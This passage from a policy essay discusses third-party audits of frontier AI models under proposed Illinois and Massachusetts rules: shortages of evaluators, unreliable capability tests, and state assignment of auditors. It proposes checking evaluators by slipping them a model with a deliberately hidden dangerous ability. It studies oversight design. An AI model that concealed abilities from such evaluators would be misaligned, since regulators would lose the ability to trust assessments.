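A practical objection is that few people outside the companies can evaluate a frontier model. MultiState notes that the 2028 start date in Illinois gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Under the Massachusetts proposal, the attorney general's plan would fund new evaluators, which suggests that the proposal's supporters also expect a shortage.

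Evaluations may not require many people. Suppose six developers each need three evaluations a year, and each evaluation takes eight people six weeks. That is 18 × 8 × 6 = 864 person-weeks, or about 19 full-time staff. If each evaluation took 20 people ten weeks, the total would be 3,600 person-weeks, or about 78 staff. These figures are invented, but they suggest a shortage of dozens of people, not thousands. Recruiting them is harder, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them very well. Nuclear operators lend each other inspectors through INPO, but frontier developers are probably too secretive to do the same.

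Even skilled auditors would have to rely on unreliable tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is very hard to build an AI evaluation that measures what assessors want it to. In Gujarat, a second team could put an instrument in the same chimney and expect a similar reading. But two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so a different answer on a recheck wouldn't prove that the original evaluator had been lenient.

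A regulator could still recheck the repeatable parts of an evaluation, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it described and whether the scores come out the same. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could adapt this for AI by occasionally giving an evaluator a model in which researchers had deliberately hidden a dangerous ability. An evaluator who missed it might be careless or just have poor tests, and the regulator would want to know in either case.

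The shortage of qualified evaluators makes it more important who chooses them. If only three exist, each probably depends on a handful of clients, and a developer could put one out of business by dropping it. Having the state assign evaluators would help even with only three to choose from, because a developer could no longer drop one for a harsh report.
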